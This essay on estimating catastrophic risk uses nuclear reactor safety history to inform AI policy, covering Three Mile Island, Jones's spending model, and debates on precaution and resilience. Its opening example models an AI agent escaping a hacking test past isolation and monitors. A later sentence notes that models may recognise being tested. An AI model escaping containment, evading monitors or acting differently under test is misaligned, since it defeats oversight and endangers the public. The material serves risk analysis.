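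Suppose an AI company runs 1,000 hacking tests a year and wants to estimate the chance that an agent will escape from a test and do $10 billion of damage. All the numbers in the table are invented. The last column shows how the yearly chance of disaster changes if only that row's estimate moves across its range.

| Stage | Best estimate | Source | Plausible range | Yearly chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
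| Agent tries to leave the test | 1 test in 100 | Records of past tests | 1 in 200 to 1 in 50 | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000 |
| Isolation fails | 1 attempt in 20 | Hired hackers try to break out | 1 in 40 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 5,000 |
| Monitors miss the escape | 1 escape in 10 | Drills | 1 in 20 to 1 in 2 | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 2,000 |
| Agent does $10 billion of damage | 1 missed escape in 500 | Expert judgement | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 400 |

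The 1,000 tests lead, on average, to ten escape attempts a year, one escape every two years, and one missed escape every 20 years. One missed escape in 500 ends in disaster, so the yearly chance of disaster is one in 10,000.

The total is proportional to each estimate, so the most uncertain estimate matters most. Uncertainty about the damage changes the total by a factor of 2,500, compared with a factor of four for each of the first two stages, so the company would learn little by refining its test records.

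The institution may not need a precise damage estimate either. If it tolerates a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster each year, the experts only have to judge whether more than one in 5,000 missed escapes would lead to one.

The company can also check its estimates for the early stages long before any disaster. They imply one escape every two years on average. If they are right, the chance of three or more escapes in the first year is about 1.4%, so if that many happened, the company should suspect that the estimates are too low.

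This kind of multiplication gives a badly wrong answer if the stages are linked. Two safeguards that each fail one time in 100 will fail together one time in 10,000 if the failures are unrelated. But if a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a maintenance mistake that disables both, they will fail together slightly more often than one time in 1,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The table allows for monitors missing half of all escapes because the fault that let the agent out might also have disabled them.

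Analysts cannot calculate what level of risk is tolerable. *Big Bang, Low Bar*, by the philosopher Huw Price (2023), argues that the worse the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit. A flight and an AI system are not comparable units, so the figure is more an illustration of his principle than a usable standard.

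### The Reactor Safety Study of 1975

In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, proposed calculating the probability of disaster from a chain of small malfunctions. Within eight months the company found it could not get realistic answers. Bartel reports that its staff struggled to imagine all the ways a reactor could fail, and that the statisticians did not know the reactors and the engineers did not know statistics.

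A contractor tried again in the 1960s to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, and put it at between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run for an average of about 700,000 times the age of the universe before such an accident. The Atomic Energy Commission did not believe the estimate and blamed the error on common-cause failures.

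In 1972 the commission started a much larger study under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, partly because a senator was asking for the commission's unpublished accident estimates. About 60 people worked on the study for three years, and it cost about $4 million. The NRC, which had taken over safety regulation, published it in October 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known by its report number, WASH-1400.

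Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of a safety system and works back to the faulty parts and human errors that could cause it. The team could therefore estimate how often a system would fail even if it had never failed. The team reported that its estimates closely matched the records of whole systems where those existed.

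The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 a year for the 100 reactors expected by about 1980. Most melts would kill nobody, because although the molten core would eventually melt through the floor of the containment building, the building and the soil beneath it would trap most of the radioactivity. To estimate the harm from the other melts, the team worked through 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and nearby population. They concluded that an accident killing 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite killing 1,000 people in an American town.

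That comparison covered only deaths soon after an accident. For accidents with a one in a million chance per reactor per year, the study's figures give fewer than ten early deaths but about 170 extra cancers a year, most of them spread over a few decades.

The team thought its probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five. It admitted that nobody could prove the list of accidents was complete, but considered it unlikely that an important one was missing. It did not judge whether the risk was acceptable. The NRC went further in its press release, calling the risk "very low compared with other natural and man-made risks".

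Congressman Morris Udall complained that this gave a misleading impression of certainty, and the NRC appointed seven experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. In their 1978 report, they praised the method and called the study a substantial advance. But they could not tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low, and they thought it had greatly understated the possible error. Data were often scarce, nobody could quantify common-cause failures well, and the study team had examined only two reactors. Lewis told the NRC that the executive summary was a public statement that reactors were safe and did not summarise the report.

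The NRC accepted these findings in a January 1979 policy statement (enclosed in Lewis, 1979). It no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable, but it told its staff to keep using the parts of the study where the data were good enough.

### The accident at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, pumps that supplied cooling water failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the backup pumps did not deliver water. Pressure rose in the reactor and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

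The light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, according to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island. The operators believed the valve was shut, misread what was happening, and turned off pumps that the reactor needed. Part of the core melted, but the containment building held, and people outside received no significant dose of radiation.

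Engineers call this a small-break loss of coolant. Safety work before 1975 had concentrated on large breaks, in which a big pipe bursts and automatic systems flood the core. Rasmussen's team had concluded that small breaks contributed more to the risk, and had expected most core melts to do little harm to people outside the plant.

The team had not foreseen the accident at Three Mile Island. The reactor there had a different design from either of the two they examined, and their analysis contained no sequence in which operators turned off the pumps because they had misread an instrument. A study that lists thousands of possible accidents is also likely to include one that resembles whichever accident happens. But the team had ranked small breaks above large ones before the accident, so that ranking is harder to dismiss as hindsight.

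The accident raises more doubt about the headline estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years. Fewer than 100 reactors were operating in the three and a half years after publication, so they accumulated fewer than 350 reactor-years. At the estimated rate, the chance of a melt in that time was less than 2%. At the top of the team's stated range, one in 4,000, it was still only about 8%. One accident cannot establish the true rate, but it is consistent with the review panel's complaint that the range was too narrow. Robert Budnitz, a member of that panel who later ran the NRC's research office, still thinks the frequencies were "more or less right".

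### Why practice changed only afterwards

The analysis had been available for more than three years. In December 1978, NRC officials surveyed their own use of it and found many documents that mentioned it, but only a few licensing decisions that it had affected.

The way the NRC had presented the study helps explain this. The NRC told the public that reactors were safe, which gave nobody an urgent reason to look for the weaknesses the study described and led critics of nuclear power to distrust it. When the NRC withdrew its support for the summary, two months before the accident, newspapers reported that it had disowned the whole study, and the useful findings lost credibility along with the exaggerated ones.

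Regulators also had a well-established practice of requiring each plant to withstand a fixed list of accidents, the most important of which was a large pipe break. The president's commission thought that control rooms may have been badly designed for slow accidents because designers had concentrated on large breaks, which leave operators little time to act. It also found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it did not put safety first. If a fault affected several plants, the NRC could call it "generic" and license each plant with the fault unfixed.

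Congress's audit office, the GAO, reviewed eight investigations of the accident and reported in *Three Mile Island* (1980) that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had not considered most of them important. Physics Today reported that the president's commission was convinced that "an accident like Three Mile Island was eventually inevitable".

The accident restored the study's reputation, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The NRC began research on the omissions that the panel had criticised, including human error, fires and earthquakes. Other changes took much longer. In 1975 the study had identified a total loss of electrical power as an important danger, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988. It formally endorsed wider use of probabilistic methods in 1995.

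Even then, people disagreed about the quality of the calculations. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a longtime critic of nuclear safety regulation, objected that the NRC set no minimum standards for the accident probability estimates it required from plant owners. It also complained that the studies left out used fuel stored in pools outside the reactor.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

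A factor of five either way covers uncertainty about the numbers in a calculation. It does not cover the possibility that the calculation is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability of the event if the argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

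P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks excellent, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, in which case the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the overall risk. The possibility that the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

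If the report had given a probability of one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this point to courts judging dangerous physics experiments, and mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A judge learns almost nothing from the extra zeros, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is so much larger.

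Experts probably make serious mistakes more than one time in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

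Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw could just as easily mean that the risk is lower than calculated. But if the calculated risk is one in a billion, the true risk could be much higher and only very slightly lower. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates, so someone with an argument that AI catastrophe is 99.9% certain should be less confident than the argument implies.

For less extreme figures, the correction is smaller but still worth making. If there was a 10% chance that Rasmussen's team had made a serious mistake, and the true risk in that case was one in 1,000, the overall chance of a core melt rises from one in 20,000 to about one in 7,000.

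A second argument can reduce the problem if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. If both arguments in the one-in-a-billion example have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The total estimated risk then falls to about two in a billion. Agreement between two teams helps much less if they use the same data and theory.

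The people making an estimate may also want a particular answer. Price recalls that NASA managers told investigators of the Challenger disaster they aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 shuttle flights, while the agency's engineers put the risk at about one in 100. When the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

### Analysing risks from AI

Reactor engineers could examine a physical machine, and large releases of radioactivity almost always required the core to melt. AI has no comparable event that most disasters would require, so the list of scenarios is much harder to complete. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) considers this the main obstacle, because analysts cannot assign a probability to an event that nobody has imagined.

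One proposal is that a group should write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters should estimate the probability and cost of each. The groups would repeat this regularly, and decision-makers would receive a summary of the results. The closest precedent is the US government's terrorism insurance programme. In one exercise, it described a car bomb spreading radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, specifying the street corner and wind speed, and asked insurers what they would have to pay.

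Carpenter and colleagues model disasters as arriving at random, each with a random cost. If a type of disaster happens once in 50 years on average and costs $2 billion, the expected loss is $40 million a year. An analyst who relies only on past events will assign zero cost to every disaster that has not happened. Under the model's assumptions, adding imagined scenarios produces better estimates.

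This result comes from a model, and no group of underwriters has yet shown that it can price AI disasters accurately. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers were asked only about losses, which they can work out from the buildings and workers they cover. The probability of the attack is harder to estimate. Detailed scenarios can also mislead, because a vivid story tends to seem more likely even though each added detail makes it less likely. Having one group write the scenarios and another price them should help with that.

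Other researchers break AI misuse into stages. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, contains nine models of cyberattacks. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, estimated how an AI system with a given score on hacking tests would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. A computer then combined the estimates many times, each time drawing every value at random from its range. The results suggested that AI makes attacks more effective, but this finding depends on people's judgement of how a test score translates into real attacks.

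The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, published a similar exercise on biology in 2025. It asked 46 experts how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. The median estimate was 0.3% a year. It rose to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and fell back to 0.4% if companies also put safeguards on their models and suppliers screened orders for synthetic DNA.

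On these figures, the two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. That proportion could be right even if the 1.5% figure is far too high or too low. But most of the experts had not expected an AI model to do so well on the test until after 2030, and OpenAI's o3 model did so in 2025, so they may have misjudged the technology's effects as well.

Developers of frontier AI publish safety frameworks that are supposed to explain how they assess such risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so known methods could have closed much of the gap to a full score.

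All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them, so an outsider could not tell when a company had exceeded its own limit. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, but a vague commitment is hard to break.

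### Whether the numbers are good enough for policy

Early claims about AI and biological weapons show that a weak estimate of one stage can attract attention. In a 2023 exercise, students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack, and the researchers concluded that AI would make pandemic agents widely accessible. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues object in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) that the exercise had no comparison group using only the internet.

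Later studies compared people with and without access to a chatbot. RAND divided 45 people into teams, and OpenAI tested 100 biologists and students. Neither study found a statistically significant difference, although studies of that size can miss a modest effect. Peppin and colleagues also stress that an attacker needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill as well as information, and they wanted researchers to study every stage.

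Several of these critics worked for AI developers, including Cohere and Mistral, but they are right that the comparison is missing. Their conclusion that current models posed no immediate risk applied to the models of 2024. The o3 result and Anthropic's 2025 safeguards made the reassurance about information less convincing, but they did not show how many people could carry out the laboratory work.

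Sayash Kapoor, another author of that paper, and his fellow computer scientist Arvind Narayanan made a more general objection in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that a probability can come from past cases, a theory or personal judgement. There are no past cases of AI causing human extinction, and no accepted theory for calculating the chance. That leaves personal judgement, and nobody can check whether a forecaster is good at judging events this rare.

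It is hard to judge forecasts of rare disasters by their results. Suppose one forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters and another gives each 0.1%. If none of the disasters happens, the second forecaster looks better, but there was a 37% chance of that result even if the first forecaster's estimates were right. Forecasts of human extinction cannot be tested even once this way, because nobody would be left to check them if it happened.

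Forecasters also disagree widely. In a tournament held in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median among people with excellent forecasting records was 0.38%, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

### What analysis can do without a trusted total

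Their objection is strongest against a single estimate of the probability of human extinction, and weaker against an estimate built from stages, some of which people can test. Analysts can also compare some measures without agreeing on the total risk.

Suppose the company in the invented example can spend $2 million a year on either better isolation, which would halve the number of escapes, or a second monitoring team, which would reduce the share of escapes that are missed from one in 10 to one in 50. Isolation would remove half the risk and the team would remove 80%. The team is the better choice whether the yearly chance of disaster is one in 400 or one in a million, because the disputed estimate of damage affects both options equally.

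Writing out the stages also helps researchers decide what to study next. If chatbots already give good advice on planning an attack, another study of planning will add little, but a study of whether beginners can do the laboratory work could change the risk estimate a great deal. Critics can also challenge specific assumptions. Harold Lewis's panel could challenge the evacuation plans assumed in the Reactor Safety Study because Rasmussen's team had written them down. The NRC was similarly selective in 1979, when it rejected the study's overall risk estimate but kept the usable parts.

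The company still cannot tell whether the monitoring team is worth $2 million, because the answer depends on a probability it does not trust. By the break-even formula, the team pays for itself only if the yearly chance of disaster is above $2 million divided by 80% of $10 billion, or one in 4,000. The best estimate of one in 10,000 is too low to justify the team, but the high estimate of one in 400 would easily justify it.

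Ranking also fails when measures address different disasters. To choose between monitoring AI agents and screening orders for synthetic DNA, a government needs some idea of how likely a cyber disaster is compared with an epidemic. It could rank every measure on its list correctly and still miss the scenario that happens, just as Rasmussen's team did not anticipate that the operators would turn off the pumps.

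The most expensive decisions depend most on the total risk. The earlier $100 billion measure is worth having only if the chance of a $10 trillion loss is above 2%, and knowing that it is better than another $100 billion measure does not show whether it is worth having. The FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against risks has the same difficulty.

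## Is policy guided by risk analysis where the most important work lies?

Some people accept that estimates of catastrophic risk are poor and still think that policies based on them matter more than almost anything else a government or researcher could work on. They are usually thinking of harms that nobody could undo. Their argument has five premises:

1. Some harms cannot be undone, so people cannot learn to avoid them by trial and error.
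2. Much of the expected loss from new technology lies in rare, extreme outcomes.
3. Politics neglects these outcomes, so extra effort on them achieves more than the same effort elsewhere.
4. Acting is cheapest before the evidence is complete.
5. People should put their effort where it prevents the greatest expected loss.

Premises 1 to 4 are empirical, so evidence could support or undermine them. Premise 5 is a value judgement, and so is any decision about whose losses to count.

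### Irreversible harm and extreme losses

The point about trial and error comes from *Existential Risks* (2002), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that wars, droughts and epidemics have happened many times, and that people's attitudes to risk developed through managing them. An existential risk threatens humanity's entire future, so people might get no chance to use the experience afterwards. But they can still learn from smaller failures that come before a disaster, as reactor engineers learned from stuck valves that didn't lead to a meltdown.

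The claim about extreme outcomes comes mainly from the economist Martin Weitzman's 2009 work on climate change. Human height has a "thin-tailed" distribution, in which extremes become rare so quickly that they barely affect the average. Losses from wars and pandemics appear to be "fat-tailed", meaning that extreme events are rare but account for much of the total.

Suppose the chance that an accident is more than *x* times as bad as the mildest one is *x* to the power of −1.2. Only about one accident in 4,000 would be more than 1,000 times as bad as the mildest, but those accidents would cause a quarter of the expected loss. A record of 1,000 accidents would have a 78% chance of containing none of them.

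Weitzman added that analysts with little data on extremes are unsure how fast the probabilities fall as outcomes get more extreme, and that this uncertainty makes the tail fatter. In his model, the expected loss had no upper limit. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this result depended on special assumptions about the probabilities and about how bad near-total poverty would be. There have been too few AI disasters to tell whether the losses are fat-tailed.

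Neglect makes extra effort more valuable if people do the most useful work first. If results grow with the logarithm of spending, doubling a $10 million programme achieves as much as doubling a $10 billion one, so each extra dollar achieves a thousand times as much in the smaller programme. But people may neglect a problem because nobody knows how to solve it. In 1700 nobody was working on deflecting asteroids, and extra effort would have achieved nothing.

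Acting early is cheaper for the reason Collingridge gave, but false alarms are also most likely then. The savings must cover the money wasted on dangers that turn out not to exist.

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) argues that on many theories of value, even a fairly small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value. Much of that value comes from future people. Someone who gives them no weight, or who thinks governments owe more to people already being harmed, could accept every factual premise and still reject the conclusion. Economists can test how much the estimate depends on future people by leaving them out of the calculation.

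### What a selfish generation would spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones makes such a calculation for the United States. He began with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000).

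In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives at the end of a fixed period. They should spend on safety until another dollar would do them as much good if they consumed it. That gives

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

where *s* is the share of income they spend on safety, *δ* is the chance of extinction, and *v* is the value of their remaining lives, measured in years of consumption. The term *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones first tried cautious values: 0.01 for *η*, 1% for *δ* and 180 for *v*, because $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying them gives 1.8%, so spending about 1.8% of income would be worthwhile.

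The risk itself falls as people spend more, so he then used the formula

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀e^(−*αx*)

Here *δ*₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, *x* is spending, *φ* is the share of the risk that money could remove, and *α* measures how much each dollar achieves. The table gives his inputs.

| Input | Main value | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0–2% |
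| Share of that risk that money could remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Time until the risk arrives | 10 years | 5–20 years |
| Weight on future people | None | None |

Under the main assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP, or roughly $4.6 trillion a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving either the initial risk or the value of life lowers the best level to 8.3%. If money could remove only a fifth of the risk, it would be 5.9%. Caring about one future generation as large as the present one raises the best level from 15.8% to 29.5%.

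Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in a third of the runs, because the risk was too small or spending achieved too little. With the other main values unchanged, his approximation implies that spending is worthwhile only when the initial risk is above about a third of 1%.

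The weakest input is the estimate of how much risk the spending would remove. Nobody has evidence that a year's entire GDP would remove half of the removable risk, or even a tenth of it. AI safety also has too few trained researchers to use trillions of dollars quickly. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not give the exact right number. He concludes more modestly that people are very likely spending too little, even from a selfish point of view. That conclusion could hold despite large errors in most of his inputs, but it would fail if extra spending barely reduced the risk.

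### Waiting to learn, or learning by using

Jones assumes that developers will build advanced AI and asks only what to spend on making it safer. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that brings faster growth but may prove disastrous. If it does, some of the industries that use it will be unable to go back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there will never be one, so they should start with the least harmful uses and add others later. An industry should switch when

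yearly gain from switching > *μ* × *λ* × *r* × loss if it cannot go back

where *μ* is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, *λ* is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is, and *r* is the chance that the industry cannot switch back. In their example these are 20%, 5% and 50%. Multiplied together they make 0.5%, so at the start an industry should switch only if it gains more each year than 0.5% of the possible loss.

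After 20 years without a disaster, the 20% would have fallen to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because a more capable technology can do more damage. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so the loss from a short delay is small by comparison. Companies would adopt the technology too soon if left alone, because they bear only part of the damage. Governments could tax its use, or forbid the most dangerous uses until people know more.

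In this model people learn as time passes, at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Joshua Gans, also an economist, calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He asks what happens if people can discover the harm only by using the technology.

A simplified version of his model has two years. The technology brings $10 billion of benefits a year, but there is a 30% chance that it also causes $40 billion of damage a year. Using it therefore loses an average of $2 billion a year. If people use it fully in the first year, or have a reliable test, they know by the second year whether it is harmful. The table shows the expected total over both years.

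| How people discover the harm | Can they stop using it? | Use it in the first year | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only by using it | Yes | +$5 billion | 0 |
| Only by using it | No | −$4 billion | 0 |
| By testing it | Yes | +$5 billion | +$7 billion |
| By testing it | No | −$4 billion | +$7 billion |

People who can stop lose $2 billion on average in the first year, but have a 70% chance of learning that the technology is safe and gaining $10 billion in the second. People who cannot stop lose $2 billion on average in each year.

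The answer reverses depending on how people learn whether a technology is harmful. If they can stop using it later, they should wait when a test will reveal the harm, but start at once when only use will reveal it. If they cannot stop, Gans finds that a limited trial is sometimes best. Suppose the chance of harm is 26% and a trial covering half of all possible uses has a 50% chance of exposing it. A trial of about that size is worth roughly $1.4 billion, while full use loses money and never using the technology brings nothing.

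Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use may speed up learning. Gans was writing mainly about misinformation, lost jobs and cyberattacks. Nobody can learn from a harm that kills everyone, so for extinction the question is whether tests and smaller accidents give enough warning.

People learn less by waiting if tests miss a harm, as they may when an AI model recognises that it is being tested. Releasing something that nobody could withdraw would still be a mistake, but people might wait indefinitely without finding out whether it was safe. In the table, a reliable test adds $2 billion to the best available result when people can stop and $7 billion when they cannot. Better tests are therefore worth paying for whether or not governments slow adoption.

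### The dangers of precaution

Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because both regulating and doing nothing carry risks. A country that bans nuclear power, for example, may burn more coal.

The same difficulty applies to AI. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) imagines that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but also carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. People whose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their consumption would accept a 33% risk. People who value extra consumption less would accept 2% or less, because they already live well and mostly want more years of life. But if AI also halved death rates, even some of these people would accept a 25% risk, because they are assumed to mind dying of cancer as much as dying because of AI.

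The calculation compares having AI with never having it, and it gives no weight to people who have not been born. Governments more often choose between AI now and AI later. About 60 million people die each year, so if AI would halve that number, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or about 0.37% of everyone alive. Even if we count only living people, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points. Someone who thinks a year's delay would lower the risk by much less than that has a good reason to oppose it.

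In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), law professor Matthew Tokson argues that when nobody can calculate the odds, policymakers should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. He would apply it when a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, and he thinks AI qualifies because so many experts in the field say it creates such a risk.

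Calling a risk nontrivial requires a rough estimate of its probability, so maximin does not remove the need for one. Maximin also doesn't help much if both choices could end in catastrophe. Bostrom has suggested that only a very powerful global government might stop people from using some future inventions to destroy civilisation. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replies that creating such a government would probably increase existential risk overall. A world tyranny might be as hard to undo as some of the disasters it was supposed to prevent.

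Sunstein's objection defeats a rule that counts only the dangers of new technology, but not risk analysis that compares the dangers of acting with those of waiting. Sunstein himself supports special precautions against catastrophe, as long as people also consider what the precautions cost and what new risks they create.

### Resilience instead of prediction

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer mainly by trying things, making mistakes and building up the wealth and knowledge to recover from them. Prediction often fails, and money spent on preventing an expected danger cannot be used against an unexpected one.

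Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) similarly argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that governments should concentrate on resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it happens. Their proposals include early warning systems, defences against known risks, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose "nonproliferation", or limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning models that anyone can download.

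They also doubt that governments are entitled to impose such limits. They think a state should not restrict people's freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", and they count belief in catastrophic AI risk among these. In a reply to an earlier essay of theirs, Tokson objects that this principle would invalidate a large share of existing laws.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), by the same two writers, adds a practical objection. Nuclear inspectors can watch for enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent material, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. Supporters of controls on advanced chips would answer that chips can serve the same purpose, at least while training remains expensive.

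The paper's best examples come from software. When malicious programs called worms spread across the internet and caused billions of dollars of damage, companies paid people to report faults, tested their software automatically and repaired it more quickly. Governments did not restrict who could own a computer. The US government did try to restrict encryption software, because criminals might use it, but it eventually dropped most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

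After the worms, there were still plenty of engineers and working computers to repair the damage. Resilience cannot help after a harm from which nobody recovers, although it may stop a smaller shock from growing into one. Resilience also takes time to build. In its reply *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and predicts a profound jump in its capabilities. If that forecast is right, hospitals and power companies may have little time to adapt. Nobody can yet settle this disagreement, and a government that prepares only for slow change is relying on one side being right.

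In practice the choice is less stark. Narayanan and Kapoor call most of their proposals "no regret" policies, which would help however AI develops. Funding an early warning system before an attack is an anticipatory policy, and a government needs some risk analysis to decide whether to protect hospitals or power grids first. The clearest conflict is over whether to release powerful models for anyone to download. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour release because defenders could use the models too, but nobody could recall a model that proved dangerous.

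Politicians also neglect resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. People who prefer resilience to restrictions still have to persuade governments to pay for it before the harm occurs.

### People whom AI already harms

Another objection is that attention to catastrophes takes time and money away from people already harmed by AI systems through deepfakes, discrimination or lost jobs. Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not count against laws on such harms.

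In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people that tested part of this objection. Reading about existential risk from AI made participants more worried about that risk, but no less worried about AI's immediate harms. Lawmakers have not obviously neglected present harms either, since Congress passed the Take It Down Act but no law on catastrophic AI risk.

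Opinion surveys and legislation do not show how researchers or charities divide their money. Funders with fixed budgets have to choose between present harms and possible catastrophes, and the catastrophe should not always take priority. Suppose a funder can spend $1 billion either to prevent a certain loss of $20 billion or to halve the chance of a $10 trillion loss. If that chance is 0.1%, halving it is worth only $5 billion, so the present harm should come first. If the chance is 1%, halving it is worth $50 billion. The two options are worth the same at 0.4%, and above that the catastrophe should come first.

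Some people would put the present harm first at any of these probabilities, because its victims already exist and often had no say in the technology that hurt them. This disagreement is about fairness, so a better estimate of the risk would not end it. Incident reports and whistleblower protections avoid part of the conflict because they can expose both kinds of harm.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

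If enough future lives are at stake, even a tiny reduction in risk seems to outweigh everything else. Bostrom suggested that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. Anyone could claim that their favourite project lowers the risk by that amount, and nobody could check whether the claim was true.

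Philosophers discuss a related puzzle called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for a man's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However unlikely the stranger is to be honest, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. A method of reasoning that leads people to hand it over is flawed.

Jones avoids the problem by leaving out future people and putting a finite value on each life. If the initial risk in his model is 0.1%, the best level of spending is zero. Estimates for AI are often much higher. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But the forecasters with excellent records gave a median of 0.38% by 2100, which is close to his threshold of a third of 1%. His threshold is for a risk that arrives within ten years, so on their figures the case for large spending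 now is weak unless people give weight to future generations.

The total risk can also be substantial while each person's contribution to reducing it is tiny. A single aircraft inspector prevents very few crashes, but airlines would be foolish to dismiss all their inspectors. People have good evidence that inspections find faults, whereas the stranger offers only his word. Advocates of work on catastrophic risk should therefore be able to explain how their project would reduce that risk and what evidence would show that they were wrong.

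### A shortage of political will

Some people worried about AI think governments already have enough analysis but lack the will to act on it. AI developers could have greatly raised the scores of their safety frameworks by copying each other's best practices. Specialists have recommended for years that suppliers screen orders for synthetic DNA, but American law still did not require it in mid-2026. Governments have the same problem with floods, where the science is not disputed.

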